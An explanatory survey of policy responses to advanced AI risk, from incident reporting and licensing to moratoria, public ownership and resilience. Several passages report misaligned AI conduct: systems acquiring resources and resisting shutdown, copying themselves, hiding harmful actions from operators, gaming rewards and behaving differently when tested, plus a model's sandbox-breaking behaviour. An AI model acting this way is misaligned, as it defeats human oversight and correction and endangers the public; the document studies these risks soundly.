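# Responses to the risk of advanced AI, from incremental regulation to structural economic change

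## The risk and the two kinds of response

Proposals for dealing with the risk of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) range from reporting rules for the companies that build it to a legal ban on building it, public ownership of the companies, and an economy that no longer aims at growth. Most of the people behind these proposals fear that AI systems far more capable than humans could cause a catastrophe, at worst human extinction. They disagree about how much has to change to prevent one, partly for political reasons and partly because "the risk of advanced AI" covers several dangers with different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

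### Superintelligence, and why some researchers expect it soon

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. Programs already beat the best humans at the board game Go and at predicting how proteins fold, but they are not superintelligent because each does only one thing. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, requires a superintelligent system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to spend on a single problem, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The report sets a much lower threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does most cognitive tasks about as well as the median human. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) instead requires AGI to match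 the most competent humans, and suggests that superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs.

No such system exists yet. The argument that one could arrive soon starts with compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI. Genewein and colleagues multiply three trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute as the year before, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms reach the same performance with about a third of the compute. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

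Effective compute is an input, though, and nobody knows how much capability each further tenfold increase will add. If returns diminish steeply, exponential growth in compute yields only steady progress. AI that does AI research could make progress faster than that, because each improvement would speed up the search for the next.

Two events in November 2026 show how far this has gone. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next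 day with several checking programs. The result is astonishing, though it comes from a field where computers can check the answers.

The other event bears more directly on speed. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining research and development inside Anthropic and published its assessment on 5 November. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The factor of two is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks and falling to 1.4 when one includes models from other companies. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team had found most informative,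 according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much research labour must have sped up if the factor of two is right. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress in AI comes partly from more compute and partly from better methods. If the growth of compute does not explain the doubling, the discovery of better methods must have sped up by more than a factor of two, perhaps by two to three times. Discovering methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. On the simple assumption that the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because the easy ideas are found first, keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour, so Cotra estimates a speedup of about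 ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. If the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, the implied speedup in labour would be much smaller.

Cotra worries that this compounds, because faster researchers build better AI, which makes them faster again. Genewein and colleagues take the possibility seriously but urge caution, since self-reinforcing growth normally hits a bottleneck and levels off, and no one knows where the bottleneck lies for automated AI research. Forecasts differ accordingly. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts gave even odds of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, while Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress.

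### Three dangers

Writers commonly divide the risks of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment and structural risks, a division also described in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). The labels vary by author, but the categories differ in who or what causes the harm.

Misuse occurs when people use a capable AI system to cause harm. Someone with access to one might use it for a cyberattack or to make a weapon, or a government might use it for surveillance and mass manipulation. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, writing in the *Washington University Law Review* in 2024, gives the example of software for discovering medicines, which people can repurpose to design chemical weapons. Because the system may be following its instructions perfectly, research on making AI more obedient does little to prevent misuse and could make it easier.

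Loss of control begins with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. This can happen without ill will, because developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and the reward is only a stand-in for what they want. Kolt imagines an AI given the task of reducing energy use in water treatment plants. It might cut the power to the plants altogether, which satisfies the goal as written. Or it might learn to shut plants down only where the human operators fail to notice, and the energy figures would look excellent. Training shapes what a system does, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training and then lead to different behaviour in situations that training never covered.

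A weak system that pursues a goal its operators did not intend is a nuisance, and they switch it off. The argument about superintelligence is that they may no longer be able to. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve after a shutdown, so a sufficiently capable system would have reason to acquire resources and prevent a shutdown. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a consensus paper by 25 researchers in the journal *Science*, lists ways it could do so, including copying itself across servers, gaining people's trust, and planting vulnerabilities in code that banks and governments run on. The system could harm people without malice, by putting the resources they live on to another use.

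Parts of the mechanism already appear in existing systems. Rendall and colleagues cite cases in which AI systems knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward. They also cite evidence that the most capable models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result, which makes developers' tests less reliable. This evidence falls well short of showing that a superintelligent system would seize power, and Rendall and colleagues treat that outcome as uncertain. They quote a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such power-seeking poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

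Humans could lose influence through economic change even if nobody intends harm and every AI system does what its owner asks. As AI becomes cheaper and faster than human workers, competition pushes companies, governments and armies to use it widely and to have fewer people check its decisions. Bengio and colleagues describe influence lost this way as "freely handed over", and some authors call the result gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that people would lose their jobs and their part in economic decisions, and a state that no longer depended on them might continue to govern effectively without democratic participation.

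The three dangers of misuse, loss of control and dependence on AI can worsen one another. An institution that has handed its work to AI is less able to respond to an attack or a system out of control, and a catastrophe can push people into deeper dependence on machines, a point that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) develops. Distinguishing the dangers is still useful when assessing remedies. A rule that limits how far AI systems may act on their own makes loss of control less likely but does not stop a malicious user. Requiring human approval for important decisions might help against all three dangers, but it protects little if the people who approve lack the time, knowledge or authority to refuse.

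### Why a developer may take too little care

Kolt offers two reasons why AI companies would not take enough care on their own, even though building a dangerous product is normally bad for business. The two reasons are easy to confuse.

One of them is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. Carbon emissions are the standard example. Kolt's AI example is a tool that writes code containing security flaws. The developer collects revenue from the tool, and the programmers who use it suffer somewhat, but most of the harm falls on the people who use the finished software. They may never have heard of the tool, they would struggle to prove who was at fault, and each has lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

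The problem is worse for a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed anything a company or its insurer could pay, and beyond that point further damage costs the company nothing. The people who run AI companies would suffer in a global disaster too, and have good reason to avoid one. But their share of the loss would be minute, while the gains from being early go to them and their investors.

Kolt's other reason is the race, in which each developer gains by moving faster and taking less care than its rivals. Unlike an externality, which could exist with only one AI company, a race requires at least two, and it puts pressure even on a developer that cares a great deal about the public. Such a company may reason that if it stops for a year of safety testing, a less scrupulous competitor will take the lead and the world will be no safer. If every company reasons this way, all of them end up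 running risks that none would have chosen alone. States can fall into the same pattern. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues warn against such a race with China, which in their judgement does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

The evidence that developers underinvest in safety is weaker than the theoretical case. Bengio and colleagues estimate that only 1–3% of publications on AI concern safety, and Kolt gives a figure of around 2% for papers at the leading conference. Counts of papers are a poor guide to what companies do or spend internally, and Kolt acknowledges that the big laboratories employ teams for safety research. Competition also brings useful products to people sooner. The two arguments do establish that companies, left to themselves, have reason to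 take less care than the public would want, but not how large the gap is or what it would take to close it.

### Incremental and structural, drastic and mild

An incremental instrument changes what AI developers may or must do, but leaves ownership and the aims of the economy as they are. For example, Bengio and colleagues recommend that companies be required to report incidents. A company whose model behaves dangerously would have to inform a regulator, but it would keep its shareholders and its business, and go on competing for the same customers.

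Structural economic change alters who owns AI companies, how firms are rewarded, or what the economy is organised to achieve. For example, a government could acquire a fifth of the shares in each leading AI company and pay the dividends to its citizens. The public would then own part of the industry and receive some of the wealth that would otherwise have gone to private investors.

An incremental response can still be radical, because people in this debate use "radical" both for measures that restrict AI development severely and for measures that reach deep into the economic order. A moratorium, a legal halt to a defined kind of AI development, is radical only in the first sense. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and few demands on AI companies could be more drastic. Yet the companies would stay in private hands, and the rest of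 the economy would carry on much as before. Bengio and colleagues propose measures ranging from incident reporting to licences and government powers to halt development, but they don't propose a change of owner. Even a moratorium therefore counts as an incremental instrument by the definition above.

The public shareholding is the reverse case. It changes ownership, which many people would call radical, but may not limit what the laboratories build or how fast they build it. It could even give the treasury a financial interest in faster development. A government can combine the two by taking over a company and then closing its most dangerous projects, but it has to decide on each separately.

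Anyone who argues that AI calls for radical measures must say how severe and how deep the problem is, and the answer depends on which danger they mean. If the state buys the company that made a misaligned system, the system is still misaligned. New owners help with misalignment only if the pursuit of profit was preventing caution. The usual remedy for an externality is to make the producer pay for the harm, which doesn't require a new owner but is difficult when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for. Public ownership within one country could end a race among that country's companies without changing the race between states.

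Loss of influence through economic change looks like the hardest danger to address with incremental measures, since people could lose their income and bargaining power even if every developer obeyed every safety rule. That does not mean the remedy must be a change in ownership, much less an end to economic growth. Some writers doubt that AI will require unusual measures at all, because they expect a technology on the scale of the internet that arrives slowly enough for societies to adapt. The question is how deep a change, if any, each of these dangers requires.

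## How writers have arranged the options

American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them. Their subjects included faked videos, biased decision-making software, and AI systems that slip out of human control, and the press called all of it "AI legislation". Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), who give these figures in *Mapping AI Policy*, think the single label makes it hard to discuss what any bill is for.

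Writers on catastrophic risk have classified the proposals in several ways. Their classifications mostly don't contradict one another, because they use different criteria, such as where a constraint acts or how much justification a government owes the people it restricts. None of them works as a general scale from mild to drastic, since a measure can rank near the bottom of one and near the top of another.

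### Where a constraint acts

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey that first circulated in 2013, sorts proposals by where the constraint acts. Societal proposals change what people and institutions do. External constraints restrict an AI system from outside. Its developers might run it on an isolated computer, or test it with a "honey-pot", a resource it would want but must not touch. Internal constraints are part of the system's design. Developers might build an "oracle" that only answers questions, or a system that learns human values and acts on them.

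These approaches depend on one another. Sotala and Yampolskiy find a consensus that external constraints would fail against a system far more intelligent than its guards, so confinement is at best a temporary measure. Some societal proposals need trustworthy AI to police untrustworthy AI, so they can't be carried out until someone works out how to design trustworthy AI.

Sotala and Yampolskiy divide the societal proposals into five responses and give a verdict on each:

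- **Do nothing.** This makes sense only to someone confident that AGI is very remote, that it poses no major risk, that no useful work is possible yet, or that human extinction wouldn't matter. They point out that people study asteroid defence although the chance of a civilisation-threatening impact this century is around 0.1% at most.
- **Integrate AI with society.** Laws, property rights and taxes would let humans and AGIs live side by side, much as workers let pensioners keep their savings. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that this is enough. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, because the wage at which anyone would still employ a horse no longer paid for its feed.
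- **Regulate research.** Proposals include review boards, treaties, surveillance and public money for safety work. They are generally in favour, mainly because an arms race looks so much worse, but they don't know which kind of regulation would work.
- **Enhance human capabilities.** People might keep up with machines by connecting their brains to computers or by copying their minds into software. This could help for a while, though machines would probably overtake the copies in the end.
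- **Relinquish the technology.** Governments would outlaw AGI or restrict the hardware it needs. They reject this as unworkable, since no society has permanently given up a technology with so many uses.

The list starts with inaction and ends with prohibition, but it is not strictly ordered by how restrictive the options are. Making people smarter, for example, is neither a stricter form of regulation nor a milder form of a ban. Parts of the list are also out of date. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought regulation of AGI unlikely in the near future, but California and New York now require frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk, as Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality*.

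### Problems, options and proposals

*Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023) sorts research, rather than remedies, into three kinds. Some research clarifies the problem, including how soon advanced AI might arrive, who is likely to build it, and which laws already apply. Some identifies options, meaning the people and institutions that could affect the outcome and the means they have to do so. The rest recommends what to do.

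A government's power to block exports of computer chips is an option. The claim that it should block exports to country X is a proposal, and it rests on a view of the problem, perhaps that country X can't make good chips itself. Two people may agree that the government has this power but disagree about whether to use it. Maas found more organised work on the problem than on concrete proposals, which might help explain why so many proposals have the same name but differ in substance.

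Curl and Rozenshtein do something similar for legislators. They propose that a lawmaker decide which harm a bill addresses, which considerations should shape it (such as whether to act before or after the harm), and which actor it targets along a chain from chip designers to end users. They warn that measures near the start of the chain are blunter, because a limit on chips affects hospitals and universities as well as the one laboratory the legislator is concerned about.

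### Strategies for different futures

Planners also have to choose a combination of measures without knowing how the future will turn out. A 2024 work compares three overall strategies. Barnett and Scher (2025) describe it as one of the two earlier works most similar to their own *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Under cooperative development, companies go on building AI under national and international rules that favour careful developers, who use their lead to build defences. Under strategic advantage, the United States and its allies nationalise the AI laboratories, or come close to it, and try to build safe advanced AI before anyone else. Under a global moratorium, governments jointly hold back the most capable systems by limiting compute.

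Which strategy looks best depends on two unknowns: how many years remain before AI can replace a remote worker at any task, and how hard it is to align such a system with human intentions. With more than twenty years to go, cooperative development looks best however hard alignment is, because institutions and research have time to mature. With less than five years and fairly easy alignment, strategic advantage tends to be preferred, on the theory that criminals and rival states would otherwise get the technology before anyone had defences ready. If alignment is very hard and time is not long, a moratorium looks best, because nobody gains by being first to build a system that nobody can control.

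The comparison also covers how easily a government could change course. A government pursuing cooperative development can switch to either of the other strategies, but an arms race is hard to stop once rivals have joined it.

One objection is that these preferences assume the planner knows how hard alignment is. Under uncertainty, the two possible mistakes differ greatly in the harm they do, because an unnecessary moratorium delays the benefits of AI, while an uncontrolled superintelligence may end humanity. Let *p* be the probability that alignment is so hard that development without a moratorium ends in catastrophe, *L* the loss from that catastrophe, and *D* the loss from delay. If a moratorium would certainly work, it is the better choice whenever *pL* > *D*. If the catastrophe is a hundred times as bad as the delay, the moratorium is better whenever *p* exceeds 1%, so even a planner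 who is 90% sure that alignment is easy should choose one.

Defenders of the comparison reply that a moratorium might fail, and that a half-successful one could be the worst outcome because only careful developers would stop. If *q* is the chance that the moratorium holds and *F* is the extra harm if it doesn't, the condition for it to be worthwhile becomes *qpL* > *D* + (1 − *q*)*F*. With *p* at 10% and *L* still at a hundred times *D*, a moratorium with a 50% chance of holding is worthwhile only if *F* is less than eight times *D*. With a 10% chance of holding, it is not worthwhile for any positive *F*.

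The objection is sound as far as it goes, and the comparison acknowledges that a full treatment of the probabilities would probably favour a moratorium more than its own does. But the objection makes the argument depend on *q* and *F* instead of *p*, and nobody has good estimates of those either.

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was worried about superintelligence long before the current AI boom. They describe four scenarios and rate each for four dangers: loss of control, misuse, war, and the lock-in of a bad regime. In the scenario they favour, countries first build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI projects everywhere, and later use it to impose a halt. They rate this scenario medium for lock-in and low for the other dangers. In a US National Project, the American government races to build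 superintelligence and dominate the field. They rate this low for misuse and high for the other dangers. They rate "Light-Touch", which is roughly today's arrangement, high for loss of control and misuse. In the remaining scenario, which they rate high for war, great powers keep one another's AI weak by threatening to sabotage it.

These ratings follow partly from Barnett and Scher's view that loss of control is the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, since anyone who holds that view will prefer not to build it. They also concede that a halt would be hard to bring about, would delay benefits and is not a complete strategy.

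The choice of scenarios matters as much as the ratings. The National Project resembles strategic advantage, and the halt is a moratorium, but none of the four scenarios closely matches cooperative development. The nearest is Light-Touch, under which governments do very little, whereas cooperative development can include strict, binding rules for private companies. Such rules are presented as the sensible default in one comparison but have no separate scenario in the other.

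### How extraordinary a measure is

The journalist Derek Thompson has argued that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" regulation, without saying exactly what would count. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who disagree with him, supply a definition in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University. It comes down to three questions:

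- Is the measure precautionary, restricting people because of harm that someone anticipates and nobody has yet demonstrated?
- Does it restrict people who are not directly responsible for the harm?
- Does it bypass the normal process of government, for example by emergency declaration or executive order?

The more often the answer is yes, the stronger the case for the measure has to be. Even one yes may make it somewhat extraordinary. Kapoor and Narayanan place voluntary agreements to test models before release fairly low on this scale, and call export controls on chips modest because countries routinely restrict the sale of sensitive goods. They place licences that let a government decide which models a company may release much higher. They would rather build resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, which they think needs no extraordinary powers.

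The scale rates how much a measure harms liberty and democratic procedure, not how well it reduces the risk, so a low score doesn't show that a measure works. Kapoor and Narayanan's question about responsibility works well for misuse, their main subject, but less well for misaligned systems. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, a limit on releases burdens the company instead of the attacker. But if a misaligned system does the damage by itself, there is no attacker, and the company that built it is about as directly responsible as anyone could be. The same licence would then seem less extraordinary.

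Winter and Bullock arrange the options by when governments should act. Some writers would leave AI to the market. Others would regulate in advance, either because they think regulators can foresee the harms or because they want developers to prove safety first. Winter and Bullock would avoid heavy regulation for now and build up the government's expertise, information and legal authority so that it could act competently later. They call this radical because they would spend almost unlimited public money on it. AI companies would bear hardly any of the cost and might barely notice the policy.

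### Six measures in three schemes

The differences between the schemes are easier to see when each is applied to the same measures. The table places six common measures in the closest category of each scheme: a company's promise to test its models, a licence that a developer needs before releasing one, legal liability for harm, limits on the sale of advanced chips, a moratorium, and a government equity stake.

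| Measure | Sotala and Yampolskiy: kind of response | Kapoor and Narayanan: how extraordinary | Barnett and Scher: nearest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitment | Regulate research (self-imposed) | Low | Light-Touch |
| Licensing | Regulate research | High | Off Switch |
| Liability | Integrate with society | Low | Light-Touch |
| Chip controls | Relinquish the technology | Modest | National Project, or Halt |
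| Moratorium | Relinquish the technology | Highest | Halt |
| Public equity stake | Integrate with society | Lowest | National Project |

Some of these placements come directly from the sources, while others required judgement. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss review boards that could forbid research, which are close to licensing, and they put limits on hardware next to an outright ban on AGI. Their categories have no obvious place for a company's promise. Liability and the equity stake go under integration because Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss legal controls there, along with taxes to support people displaced by machines.

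Liability ranks low on Kapoor and Narayanan's scale because courts impose it after someone has been harmed. An equity stake ranks lowest if the legislature approves the money and the owners sell willingly, because the answer to all three of the scale's questions is then no. It would rank much higher if a president seized the shares under emergency powers.

Writers disagree about whether licensing or chip controls are more drastic. Sotala and Yampolskiy put hardware limits in their most drastic category and review boards in a milder one, while Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls modest and licences alarming. The rankings differ partly because the hardware measures differ. The proposals in Sotala and Yampolskiy's older survey include banning the production of faster processors and destroying existing ones, which is much more drastic than refusing to sell them to a rival.

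Ordering the options by Barnett and Scher's ratings of the risk of war, from lowest to highest, changes the arrangement much more. The moratorium and licensing come first, followed by company commitments and liability. The equity stake comes last, along with chip controls if they are meant to keep a national lead. The moratorium moves from the drastic end to the safe end, and the equity stake moves in the opposite direction.

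Placing the government stake beside the National Project is unfair in one respect. Barnett and Scher rate entire scenarios, and a government that owns a fifth of a company's shares is not necessarily racing anyone and could vote for caution. The stake belongs there only because no other scenario gives the government a direct part in running AI development. Of the six items in the table, the only structural change is also the least extraordinary.

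### Ownership and the aims of the economy

In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), the ecologist Salvador Pueyo complains that people who study superintelligence treat the risk as technical and don't question the economic system. Citing Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, Pueyo says most research concerns how to align a machine with its programmer's goals. Pueyo worries that competition for growth among firms could harm people even if every machine were perfectly aligned with the market.

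The charge that the field sees only a technical problem was half right about Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey but is mostly wrong about later work. They discuss law, treaties, surveillance and even lobbying at length. But of the seven approaches they single out as most promising, five concern the design or confinement of machines, and only regulation is political in the ordinary sense. Later classifications are largely about what governments should do.

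Ownership is a more complicated case. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention that automation could transfer ever more wealth and power to the owners of AGIs, then turn to systems that cause harm despite their owners' good intentions. Maas lists inequality, and the erosion of values through competition, among the problems researchers have identified. Maas's example proposals are mostly pauses, licences, safety practices, controls on the inputs to AI, and new institutions. International research hubs come closest to a change of ownership, but only if they are publicly owned. Curl and Rozenshtein include economic harm and inequality among their six kinds of harm and want lawmakers to consider how a measure affects the concentration of power.

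When writers propose public control as a remedy, the purpose is usually security. The strategic-advantage plan and the National Project would nationalise laboratories to win a race or keep dangerous technology out of the wrong hands. The three-strategy comparison also allows for a close partnership between government and a few favoured companies under cooperative development, also for safety, and states that it is not trying to solve every social or economic problem. Kapoor and Narayanan's three questions are about restrictions and procedure, so they would apply in the same way to private and public industry.

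Pueyo's complaint is most justified when it concerns the aims of the economy. None of these classifications has a category for the proposal that an economy should stop pursuing growth. Barnett and Scher count fast economic benefits as an advantage of Light-Touch and slow ones as a drawback of the halt they favour. Curl and Rozenshtein explicitly exclude the environmental harm from training and running AI, which an advocate of degrowth would consider important.

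Winter and Bullock take the opposite position from Pueyo on growth. They suggest that growth might reduce the danger, because a richer society would be more willing and able to pay to prevent catastrophes. They offer this only as plausible, and a richer society could just as well spend the money on building superintelligence sooner.

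## The case for ordinary policymaking and resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan, who devised the scale of extraordinary measures, think AI needs neither special restrictions nor a new economy. They made the full case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. A normal technology may change nearly everything, but it does so over decades, and people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

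The slowness arises because people must build products around an invention and organisations must rearrange their work. Electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because the gains came only when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, even if the models improve very fast. That would give workers time to move into new tasks and let governments regulate new uses as they appeared.

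Proponents of this approach also aren't very alarmed by races between AI developers. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the cost of accidents. Among self-driving car companies, Cruise deployed more aggressively than Waymo but fell behind, partly because regulators revoked its licence.

"AI as Normal Technology" raises concerns about capitalism, but its proposed remedies leave the economic order in place. If AI is a normal technology, the paper argues, the most important harms are likely to be inequality, job losses in some occupations, surveillance and concentrated power, much as industrialisation brought harsh working conditions. It recommends stronger safety nets, more competition, and taxes on AI companies to fund journalism and the arts.

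Slow adoption does not protect against misuse, as they acknowledge, because a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out, so they need a separate argument about misuse.

### Why restricting models might fail

Nonproliferation, the obvious response to a dangerous capability, means preventing its spread by restricting models, chips or knowledge. This has worked tolerably well for nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their later Knight Institute essay that AI has no such bottleneck. They note that the main techniques are public and estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of widely available ones.

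Falling costs make the problem worse. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Twenty-nine organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3 by 2024.

A government that insisted on containment would therefore have to keep widening its controls. It would start with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, then restrict paid access to the companies' own models, and perhaps eventually decide what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask advocates of restrictions to say where they would stop. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some.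 Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

Controls can widen quickly. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from two new models. According to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026), the company responded by suspending the models for every customer.

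Containment also depends on a single barrier, which one theft, leak or cheaper training method defeats. If the government has relied on that barrier, nobody is prepared when it fails. Restrictions would also leave fewer models in use, so one flaw could affect many products at once, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

The argument is strongest against a permanent ban on a fixed level of capability and weaker against a temporary restriction on the newest models, which only a few companies can build at any one time. Bernardi and colleagues think such restrictions may remain feasible. Even a six-month delay is worthwhile if people use the time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricted access might help in the short run.

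### Adapting society to the technology

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish between modifying capabilities and adapting to them. A developer modifies capabilities by not building a dangerous system, by training it to refuse certain requests, or by limiting who can use it. Adaptation means reducing the harm from whatever AI systems are available. Climate policy has the same division between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world.

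Adaptation can act at three points. Suppose terrorists want to use AI to attack a power grid. Governments can make the attempt harder or riskier, for example through international agreements to track and prosecute attackers (avoidance). Grid operators can find and repair weaknesses so that the attempt fails (defence). If it succeeds anyway, hospitals with backup power keep running while engineers restart the grid using a rehearsed plan (remedy). In this scheme, resilience is a society's capacity to keep identifying and carrying out such measures.

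Bernardi and colleagues recommend adaptation alongside controls on AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and want policymakers to reject nonproliferation, with limited exceptions. One of their reasons is that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A persuasive email may be marketing or the start of a fraud, depending on what the sender does next. Spam filters and browser warnings stop the fraud whether a person or a machine wrote the email.

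Supporters of this approach cite cybersecurity as their main precedent. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws (known as bug bounties), improving browsers and operating systems, and repairing flaws faster. Nobody restricted access to computers. Companies also automated their testing with tools such as "fuzzers", which bombard a program with unusual inputs until something breaks. For years, such tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them, but defenders have gained more from them than attackers because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

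Proponents of resilience argue that someone who has the information to make a biological weapon still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can track access to dangerous materials, have suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in these safeguards. These measures help whether the attacker learned from an AI model or from a textbook.

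Defending against biological threats differs from defending software in two ways. Screening and tracking are a form of nonproliferation, applied to materials instead of models. This fits the argument about uranium, because a physical bottleneck exists, but it also means the defence depends on suppliers, whom attackers could evade. Biological defence is also slower, since a software company can send a repair to millions of computers in days, but nobody can protect a population against a new disease that quickly.

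### Thompson's objection and Claude Mythos Preview

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, calls *AI as Normal Technology* one of the best and wisest pieces he has read about AI. He thinks its economics fit the evidence, since growth was average and unemployment was below 5% in May 2026. But he disagrees with it about danger. AI systems develop abilities that their makers did not foresee, and he thinks this can justify stopping a company from selling a product.

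*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that AI's surprises are normal too, since nobody predicted the social effects of cars or social media from the technology alone. But those effects built up as millions of people used the technology, whereas an AI model's unexpected ability exists as soon as the developer finishes training it, before anyone outside the company has had a chance to adapt.

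Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example. On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced that the model could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* explains that Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks and that its skill came from general training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. The company withheld the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to organisations that maintain important software, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. The project began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic added roughly 150 more in June. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

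The trade newsletter Resilient Cyber relayed a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group had breached the containment early by obtaining access through a contractor. Its next issue reported that the security company XBOW had found similar hacking ability in GPT-5.5, which any ChatGPT subscriber could use. Anthropic has since made later models of this class generally available with safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the November version blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests.

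All this supports Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of how long a restriction lasts. It also supports Thompson, because Anthropic held back a product on grounds of danger, to give defenders time. The restricted release controlled a capability in order to aid adaptation, and Bernardi and colleagues had recommended such staged releases two years earlier. But the company chose the restriction voluntarily, so the objection to government compulsion doesn't apply.

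### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Whether the head start was useful depends on how many flaws people repaired. By 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives Anthropic's later count of at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July.

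Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, have not kept up with the discovery of flaws. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record of open-source flaws, with only 217 marked as fixed. Over the previous two months, the record had gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

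Those figures somewhat overstate the failure. Many findings still await human review, some are duplicates or mistakes, and the record omits some repairs. It also leaves out companies that repair their own code, which have done much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and business customers using a public Claude model fixed over 2,100 in three weeks. AI does seem to favour defenders who have paid staff and control the code. Schools, small hospitals and overloaded volunteers get much less from it.

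So far, attackers have made little use of the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck credited the company with finding 442 published flaws and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them. This is reassuring about flaws that defenders find first, but it doesn't measure what attackers find for themselves. Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, a doctrine by Estonian officials and outside experts, conclude that the economics have shifted against the defender. Attackers used to take months to exploit a flaw after it became public, and now they take days or sometimes hours. An organisation that takes a month to install a repair is therefore exposed for most of that month. Hurrying also carries risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, notes a rise in outages that operators blamed on overload from AI or on rushed repairs.

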